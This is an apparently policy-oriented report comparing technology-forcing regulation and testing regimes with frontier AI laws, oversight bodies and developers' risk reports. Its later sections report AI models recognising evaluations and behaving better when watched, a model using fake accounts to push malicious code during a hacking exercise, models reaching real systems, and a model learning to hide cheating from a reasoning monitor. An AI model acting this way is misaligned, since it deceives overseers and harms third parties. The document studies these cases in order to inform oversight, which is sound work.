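The Clean Air Act of 1970 called for a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency's timeline, *Milestones*, gives the limits as 0.41 grams per mile of hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and 3.4 grams per mile of carbon monoxide. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) notes that carmakers could use any technology they liked. The Act therefore imposed an outcome duty, but a numerical one. According to Equitable Growth (2016), economists call such a law "technology-forcing" because it sets a target that existing technology can't reach.

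Testers drive a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, collect the exhaust and measure the pollutants. If the limit is 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, a car that emits 3.5 fails. Carmakers needed a government certificate before they could sell a new model, so a device that didn't clean the exhaust was no use to them. A school, by contrast, can pass its inspection with a scanner that doesn't find knives.

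Carmakers introduced the catalytic converter in 1975 after realising that minor engine changes would not be enough, according to Legal Planet's *Weakening vehicle standards ignores decades of successful innovation* (2018). In the converter, exhaust flows over a metal catalyst that helps turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. A version that also breaks down nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the government had to change the fuel as well, and the EPA began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s.

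The timetable slipped, as it later did for accessible websites. According to the EPA, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, six years after the original deadline. Carmakers still made progress in the meantime by fitting converters to meet looser limits.

The EPA credits its standards with having "directly sparked" the development of the catalytic converter. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. Nearly all carmakers adopted the expensive equipment when the limits took effect, even though few buyers had been willing to pay for it. Legal Planet cites research that found a correlation between technology-forcing rules and patents for emission controls, though some of those inventions might have appeared without the rules. After decades of tighter limits, cars are 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog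 and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026).

A fixed test gives companies a reason to pass it without reducing pollution. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. Researchers had found higher emissions when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. A good mandate therefore also needs checks after the sale. Since 1983, areas with air pollution problems have required periodic inspections of cars already in use.

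A similar rule for weapons detectors might require them to find 95% of the dummy weapons that testers carry through and to stop no more than 5% of harmless visitors. Such a rule would be much harder to write for software that looks for suicidal pupils, since nobody knows which pupils it should have flagged.

### Age estimation and a public test

Laws meant to protect children online have created demand for software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Unlike buyers of school scanners, buyers of this software have a free public test. Developers anywhere in the world can submit an algorithm as often as every four months to NIST, the US standards agency, which runs it and publishes the results. None of the vendors in the FactSheet study offered buyers such a comparison.

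For its first report on the current test, in May 2024, NIST used about 11.5 million photographs from visa applications, police mug shots, border webcams and immigration applications. On the visa photographs, the average error had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1.

A law that required only "age estimation" would have accepted all six algorithms NIST tested, although their accuracy differed widely. For children aged 13 to 16, the average error ranged from about 2.5 years for the best algorithm to 5.2 for the worst, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. NIST also modelled the practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. On immigration photographs, the share of people the software wrongly let through ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%.

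Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that by October 2024 a new algorithm from the British company Yoti had an average error of 1.88 years on ages 13 to 16. The algorithm placed only 57% of these teenagers in the correct age group, and it wrongly placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 in that group. If 1,000 children from each group tried to join a website for teenagers, the software would misjudge 430 of the teenagers and let in 83 of the younger children. The website would need another way for the 430 to prove their age.

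No age estimation algorithm is best for every purpose. In March 2026 the American vendor ROC (2026) announced that it ranked first in the world for ages 13 to 16. But in September Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings changed depending on which ages mattered most, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the age limit. A website for teenagers and a shop that sells alcohol might reasonably choose different products.

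NIST's test also leaves a good deal unmeasured. The visa photographs it used are usually much clearer than a selfie taken in a dark bedroom. The test can't show how many children would ask an older brother to sit in front of the camera, or whether a website that checks ages is any safer for the children who use it. NIST makes no recommendation about whether the software suits a particular use. It also found that errors were almost always higher for female faces, for unknown reasons.

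The laws probably encouraged vendors to improve by giving them more customers, but better AI would have made the software more accurate anyway. NIST's public test also seems to have helped. Yoti and ROC both advertise their results, so they have a commercial reason to compete on accuracy. Companies that sell weapons scanners have no comparable ranking.

### What happened when banks had to check their models

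American banks use models to decide who gets a loan, look for fraud and estimate losses. From 2011, federal regulators expected banks to validate these models by having objective experts check that they work as intended. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Validation under the new guidance still involves examining a model's design, comparing its predictions with what happened, and watching for deterioration. A bank should validate a model it buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code. It could check how many borrowers the model rated as safe later failed to repay.

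The guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this leaves many questions about AI for bankers to sort out.

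Regulators have since given their examiners more to work with. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework that covers generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the damage it could do, so a simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order.)

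Small banks did too much in response to the old guidance, which advised banks to validate models "at some fixed interval". Some took this to mean every year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) says that even small, simple banks ran full annual validations or set up their own modelling teams, whether or not their risks justified it. They made much the same mistake as school staff who thought the law required monitoring software, but the banks paid for unnecessary testing rather than an untested product. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the head of the American Bankers Association said the old guidance had created uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate. The association represents the banks that paid for the testing, and neither it nor the OCC offered evidence of how much the extra validation improved the models.

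Small banks that use the same vendor's model could share one detailed validation, then each check the results on their own borrowers.

Banks also have a stronger reason than schools to do this work. A bank with a poor credit model loses money when borrowers default, so it can see the problem in its own accounts, while a school with a poor scanner may never find out. If regulators gave schools guidance as loose as the 2026 version, far fewer would probably follow it.

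### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before sale | Keeps bad products away from buyers | Costs time and money, and an update can make the result obsolete |
| Shared public testing | One test serves every buyer | Test conditions may differ from those at a particular school |
| Performance standards instead of named products | Sellers can use any technology that gets the result | Testers must be able to measure the result |
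| Funding for evaluation and staff | Poorer institutions can afford to check | Some buyers may not want to know the answer |
| Contracts that allow exit | A bad purchase costs less | The buyer has to notice the failure and may still need a replacement |
| Action against false claims after the sale | Honest sellers face no extra delay | Buyers have already paid, and a settlement may not show how well the product works |

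For most of the tools schools and hospitals buy, governments should probably start with shared testing. Without it, legislators don't know what performance to require, and buyers don't know when to use an exit clause. Once there are results, a law can set a minimum standard and let institutions choose among the products that meet it.

Testing before sale is worth the delay when a product's mistakes can seriously hurt people, but requiring approval doesn't guarantee much evidence. American regulators clear many medical devices based on their similarity to devices already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The radiology products sold in Europe all had certificates, but most lacked published evidence of anything beyond accuracy. Legislators who want evidence that patients benefit have to require it explicitly.

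Exit clauses are easy to add to a contract, but they may do little on their own. Most of the school districts that could cancel their Evolv contracts kept them. A legal duty to have detectors makes cancelling harder, because a school that removes a bad detector could be breaking the law until it installs another. Legislators could fix this by giving schools a grace period to replace a product that fails a test.

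### Proposals for school software

In 2026 a legislator introduced *House Bill No. 3281* in the Missouri House of Representatives, which would stop schools from using student software without an independent review. The bill defines "independently verified" as checked for safety, effectiveness and compliance by an "impartial, separate third party who is not involved with its creation or management". The evaluator couldn't have any financial or contractual relationship with the vendor or take payment from it, and would have to use public methods. Schools could cancel without penalty if a vendor broke the state's privacy agreement and didn't fix the violation.

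These rules would remove the conflict of interest of a company paying its own auditor. But the bill's provisions on evaluation don't say who would pay instead. If districts paid, the smallest would struggle, and several might pay for separate reviews of the same product. The state board would list qualified evaluators and reviewed software but would not approve any product itself.

The bill would also miss most of the safety tools that schools buy. It covers software for pupils to use, which excludes weapons scanners. A program that scans messages for signs of self-harm might count, but the required review would test whether it helps pupils learn, which wouldn't show how well it detects self-harm.

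Under Missouri's proposal, a vendor would need evidence that its product works in classrooms before any school in the state could use it, so the evidence would have to come from other states. If every state passed the same law, no new product could get into a classroom to be tested. The bill gives schools 24 months to bring existing contracts into compliance, but new products would need an exception for trials.

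The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* focuses on high-risk AI, such as tools that assess threats or influence discipline. A district would have to record who tested the product, whether the tester had a stake in the sale, and how often the product makes mistakes. It would publish an assessment before signing, and its contract would include the right to independent audits and to leave if the product failed. Asking whether the tester had a stake in the sale is especially useful, because a clerk with no technical training can ask this and understand the answer.

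The checklist would also require districts to declare whether a product is safe or too dangerous for schools, which many could not judge. The federation proposes that states give them technical help, which would matter more than the checklist. It also wants states to prohibit or strictly limit AI that labels objects as weapons. A complete ban would end the false alarms that bring armed police to a pupil, but it would prevent anyone from finding out whether a better detector could work in schools.

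### When is it better to buy before the evidence is in?

Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths, because if a tool works, every year of delay leaves people unprotected. Whether to wait depends on how likely the tool is to work, how much harm it would do if it failed, and whether early buyers will learn anything.

Suppose a state has 1,000 schools and is planning for the next five years. A tool costs each school $10,000 a year and, if it works, prevents harm worth $30,000 a year. A two-year trial would cost $1 million and show whether the tool works. Every school would then use it if it works, and otherwise none would.

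| What the state does | Expected gain if the tool has a 50% chance of working | Expected gain if it has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All schools wait two years for another state's trial | $30 million | $54 million |
| Half the schools buy now as part of a trial | $34 million | $70 million |
| All schools buy now and nobody tests | $25 million | $85 million |

With these numbers, buying during a trial is best when the chance that the tool works is between about 37% and 65%. Waiting is better below that range, and buying everywhere at once is better above it. Waiting also depends on another state being willing to run the trial, because there will never be a result if every state waits.

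The answer changes if a bad tool hurts people as well as wasting money. Suppose a tool that doesn't work also causes $10,000 of harm per school each year, perhaps because police respond to false alarms. At a 50% chance of success, the trial would gain $29 million, slightly less than waiting, and buying everywhere would gain nothing on average.

A staged rollout lets some institutions use the tool early and still produces evidence. Suppose 300 hospitals want a new weapons detector. Before any of them buys it, an evaluator with no stake in the sale decides what to count and what result would end the programme. The hospitals then draw lots, and 100 start in January, 100 in July and 100 the following January. During the first year, the evaluator compares hospitals that have the detector with those still waiting. Testers carry the same dummy weapons through both groups' entrances.

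Software that produces alerts or scores can first run with its results hidden from staff, as suggested for sepsis models. Some staff can then see the results while others can't, as in Colorado's child-welfare trial. Bank regulators' advice for urgent cases is also useful. A bank that must use a model before validating it should tell the people affected about its limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

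A legal deadline can ruin this kind of study, because if all 300 hospitals must have a detector on the same day, no comparison group remains. Legislators could instead count taking part in an approved trial as compliance, so that hospitals in the last group don't face penalties for waiting. They could also let schools and hospitals end their contracts if the detector fails.

A Utah bill from February 2026 would have set up something similar for AI in schools. The Utah Legislature's *SB0322* (2026), as introduced, provides for pilots with yearly safety reviews and independent evaluation. Statewide adoption would need the legislature's approval, and the programme would end after five years unless legislators renewed it. But the bill appropriates no money, so the evaluators would need other funding, possibly from the vendors.

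## What must frontier AI developers do by law, and who checks it?

No law in force in December 2026 sets a score that a frontier AI model must reach before its developer can release it, whereas the exhaust limits of 1970 gave carmakers a number for each pollutant. AI developers mostly have to write down how they manage serious risks, follow what they have written and report accidents. How much this protects the public depends on what developers choose to test and whether anyone else can check their work.

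None of the rules requires developers to use a specific product or technique. Legislators decide which models to cover mainly based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk management, security and incident reports | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
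| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, release reports and incident reports | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a filing with the state | Developers of the same models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
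| US executive order of June 2026 | Nothing, but it invites developers to give the government early access | Volunteers | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a test. Developers must evaluate any model that poses systemic risk, partly by having testers try to make it misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

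A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Developers who sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. They also agree to have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a company from outside testing. Developers who don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

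### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require any particular amount of outside assessment. When the developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.

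Legislators acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks. The law mainly adds a penalty for breaking them or making misleading statements about them. Anthropic, one of those developers, supported the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, while two technology industry groups opposed it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

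Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amended Act covers the same models as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that it now identifies large developers by their revenue.

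New York still requires more than California in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers must file an ownership statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Penalties start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations, AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports.

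### A threshold that outsiders can't check

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do, were trained with less computing than California's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that the threshold could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on the threshold had left a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

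California counts the calculations used for later training as well as those used for the original run. That could have put some Claude models over the legal threshold, but backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figures already included later training.

The company must still meet SB 53's requirements for any model above the threshold. It may choose to meet them for smaller models, but it doesn't have to publish release reports or report critical incidents for those. However, the law bars a company that develops frontier models from retaliating against a worker responsible for handling safety incidents who warns the state about catastrophic risk from a smaller model.

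Whether the law covers a model depends on how much compute was used to train it, which laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore had no reliable way to tell which Claude models were covered, and public estimates of their training compute had been too high.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, where the EU already has it. That would cover more models, including Anthropic's own, but a regulator would still have to rely on the developer's figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them.

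Measuring a model's ability might work better than measuring compute, though it wouldn't solve the problem of secrecy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits. But the figure leaves out whatever a model learns in the second stage, and it also comes from the developer.

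### Is the federal framework a licence?

Federal policy is formally voluntary for developers. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

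Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which temporarily took them off the public market. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, that these steps amount to licensing, because a developer that has seen the government pull a competitor's product can't treat the next request as optional. Conner (2026) returned to the argument in October in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions*.

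Conner works for a left-leaning think tank that is highly critical of the administration, and the evidence consists of one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch. The export controls also came from a separate legal power, and Conner accepts that their use may have been legitimate. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully create a mandatory licence without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. But a court can rule only if a company sues, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to comply.

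"Licensing" is a fair description of the pressure on developers, but the system lacks some of the usual protections of a licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised its framework in August but still hadn't published it in September. It remained unpublished at the time of Conner's October article. The public therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether the government treats competitors equally.

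### The Paris declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on November 9, 2026. It commits developers to have ways of shutting down their models, and to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The testing must be consistent with existing practices, so a signatory could argue that it already does enough. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google, Meta and the US government are not on the list.

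The declaration sets no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. But the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. If they follow through, a country that can't afford its own evaluators could at least compare models.

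### Who can check

The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or hire experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses and can order a dangerous model off the market. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on other matters, such as research funding and helping businesses adopt AI.

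In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. SB 53 itself appropriated no money for either office. The attorney general may depend heavily on employees who report problems, because the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. It does require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would help an investigator who already suspected a problem.

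New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to check developers' compliance. Large developers share the cost of running the office, but they can't choose a more lenient checker, as a company buying a SOC 2 report can. The office will share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to Davis Polk.

The US government's civilian AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in poor shape. It is part of the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said staff had been asked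 to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three senior officials there.

Supporters of the White House's role say it could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. At least one developer, OpenAI, has asked for the centre to get more money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

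Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre. It has relied on developers' consent to test their models.

### Is the checker the poor party?

In the school cases, the buyer could not afford to test what it bought. A frontier developer can usually afford to test its own model, so the weak party may now be the official who has to check the result. The budgets partly support this. California counts a company as a large developer only if it takes in more than $500 million a year, so even the smallest has revenue at least 50 times the American centre's budget and about six times the British institute's.

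But developers don't spend all their revenue on safety, and checking a model costs much less than building one. The NSA, which runs the classified tests, also has a large budget. Lawfare pointed out in June that the executive order had moved the review of frontier models from the civilian office to the security agencies. The United States may therefore have a well-funded checker, but one that tests for hacking ability and doesn't publish its findings.

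Penalties matter as much as budgets. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $600 million in the EU but about $1 million in California, which is roughly 26 minutes of revenue. California could spend more proving a complicated violation than it would recover. The company might still care about publicity or being caught in a false statement, but the fine alone would hardly change its plans.

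Outside evaluators may also be unable to share much of their evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who disagreed with METR's judgement would have little evidence to examine, however large their budget.

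A bigger budget would help CAISSI and probably California, but it wouldn't give outsiders the right to examine a model or publish the results. A school district can test a scanner by carrying a dummy knife past it without the vendor's permission, whereas METR and the British institute need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them verify its safety practices and report incidents. None of the American laws requires Anthropic to let these evaluators in, or to keep them there if their findings embarrass the company.

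## Could frontier developers meet the requirements without becoming safer?

Frontier developers could comply with most of these laws without making their models safer. The laws mainly require them to assess risks, publish what they find and keep to their own frameworks, and a developer can do all of that with weak tests. This might only waste effort, but a detailed risk report could also lead regulators and the public to believe wrongly that someone has shown a model to be safe.

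The argument that this will happen has five steps:

1. A law requires developers to produce evidence about the safety of their models.
2. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the most serious risks, such as whether a model would deceive people once it had the chance.
3. Developers therefore report what they can measure.
4. Regulators and the public find the reports reassuring.
5. Developers release their models more widely than the evidence justifies.

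The argument fails if any step is false. It also needs a comparison with what would happen without the law, since developers were releasing powerful models before anyone required them to publish anything. A weak report makes things worse only if it leaves people more confident than they would be with no report.

Parts of the argument go back at least to 2023, when Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that hurried proposals to regulate AI "may distract, fail, or backfire." A summary by Stanford HAI, which published the brief, adds that it is sometimes not technically feasible to turn a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into something a company can apply. In a longer article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), the same researchers examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Their brief still recommended incident reports,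 along with third-party audits under government oversight, so that officials could check companies' claims without a huge staff. California has since required the incident reports but not the audits.

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called "safetywashing".

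Suppose a new model gives 150 false answers on a 1,000-question benchmark where the old one gave 300, only because it knows more. The new model is better for looking things up, but the lower count doesn't show whether it would lie about something it knows, and a more knowledgeable model could do more damage if it did. Ren and colleagues wanted safety measures that researchers can separate from general capability.

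Since then, outside evaluators have begun to examine a developer's whole case for safety, including evidence the public can't see. They have found problems that benchmark scores would not reveal.

### Can developers measure the risks?

The best evidence comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic started writing these reports under its own policy. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later face under that policy. The reviews therefore show how good a case a willing developer with expert staff can make. A developer that wrote a report only because the law required one might do worse.

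In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too small a sample and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

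Anthropic's August report had a similar weakness. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

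A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it safe today, but every new model weakens that reason. Showing that ability is limited also requires tests hard enough for the model to fail. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what the company provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

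A model may also recognise when its behaviour is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised an emissions test, but a language model could learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but it recognises four in five tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

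Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If training explains the improvement, the newer models are safer, but if they recognised the test, the results are much weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

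A model can also look worse than it is when it believes it is in a test, because it might do things that it would refuse to do if it thought real people could get hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

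A defender of the current laws could argue that developers employ many of the best people in the field, and that those people don't want a catastrophe either. Their expertise is a big advantage over a school district with no technical staff, but even experts can't use a measurement that nobody has invented. The incentives are also uneven, because a company bears most of the losses from delaying a release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

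Experts at different companies sometimes reach different decisions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards.

### What happens when developers improve the measurement?

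A safety metric can improve much more than the behaviour it is supposed to track. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on a task. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Counting only the cheating revealed in its reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement.

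The researchers warned developers against putting this kind of pressure on written reasoning, but legislators could create it unintentionally. If a law capped the amount of cheating visible in a model's reasoning, training the model to hide its cheating would be one of the easiest ways to comply.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists similar pressure on written reasoning among the problems that Anthropic's August report disclosed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's tests found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but also better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A regulator who saw only the first result would think oversight was getting easier.

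The current laws mostly avoid this problem because they don't prescribe a technique. A developer that finds written reasoning unreliable can switch to another check without waiting for legislators. If a 2026 rule required developers to monitor reasoning, it might stay in force long after the method stopped working.

However, the same freedom lets a developer keep a weak method. California's law may encourage developers to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking the frameworks they publish. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company has written a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its separate safety policy and has no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the charge and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

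If California can hold Anthropic only to its compliance framework, the company could drop the promises in its stricter policy without a legal penalty. Anthropic may well follow the stricter policy anyway, in which case the document that satisfies the law could demand less than the company actually does. Meyer and Rowan wrote about the opposite case, in which organisations' official documents promised more than their daily work delivered.

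### Do the reports give false reassurance?

In at least one case, the public version of a risk report sounded more certain than the private one. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

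Both versions put the most likely figure below two, so the public statement wasn't false. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well below two, when the private report said it might already have passed that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

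The public knows about these weaknesses because an outside evaluator published them, which counts against the claim that weak reports will reassure everyone. Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached the internet during hacking exercises, and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

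The risk reports contain embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz's list from the August report includes a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that only wanted to reassure readers would probably have left that out.

How much the public can rely on outside review depends on the reviewer's independence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation unpaid, which removes one reason to please Anthropic, but Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

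Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

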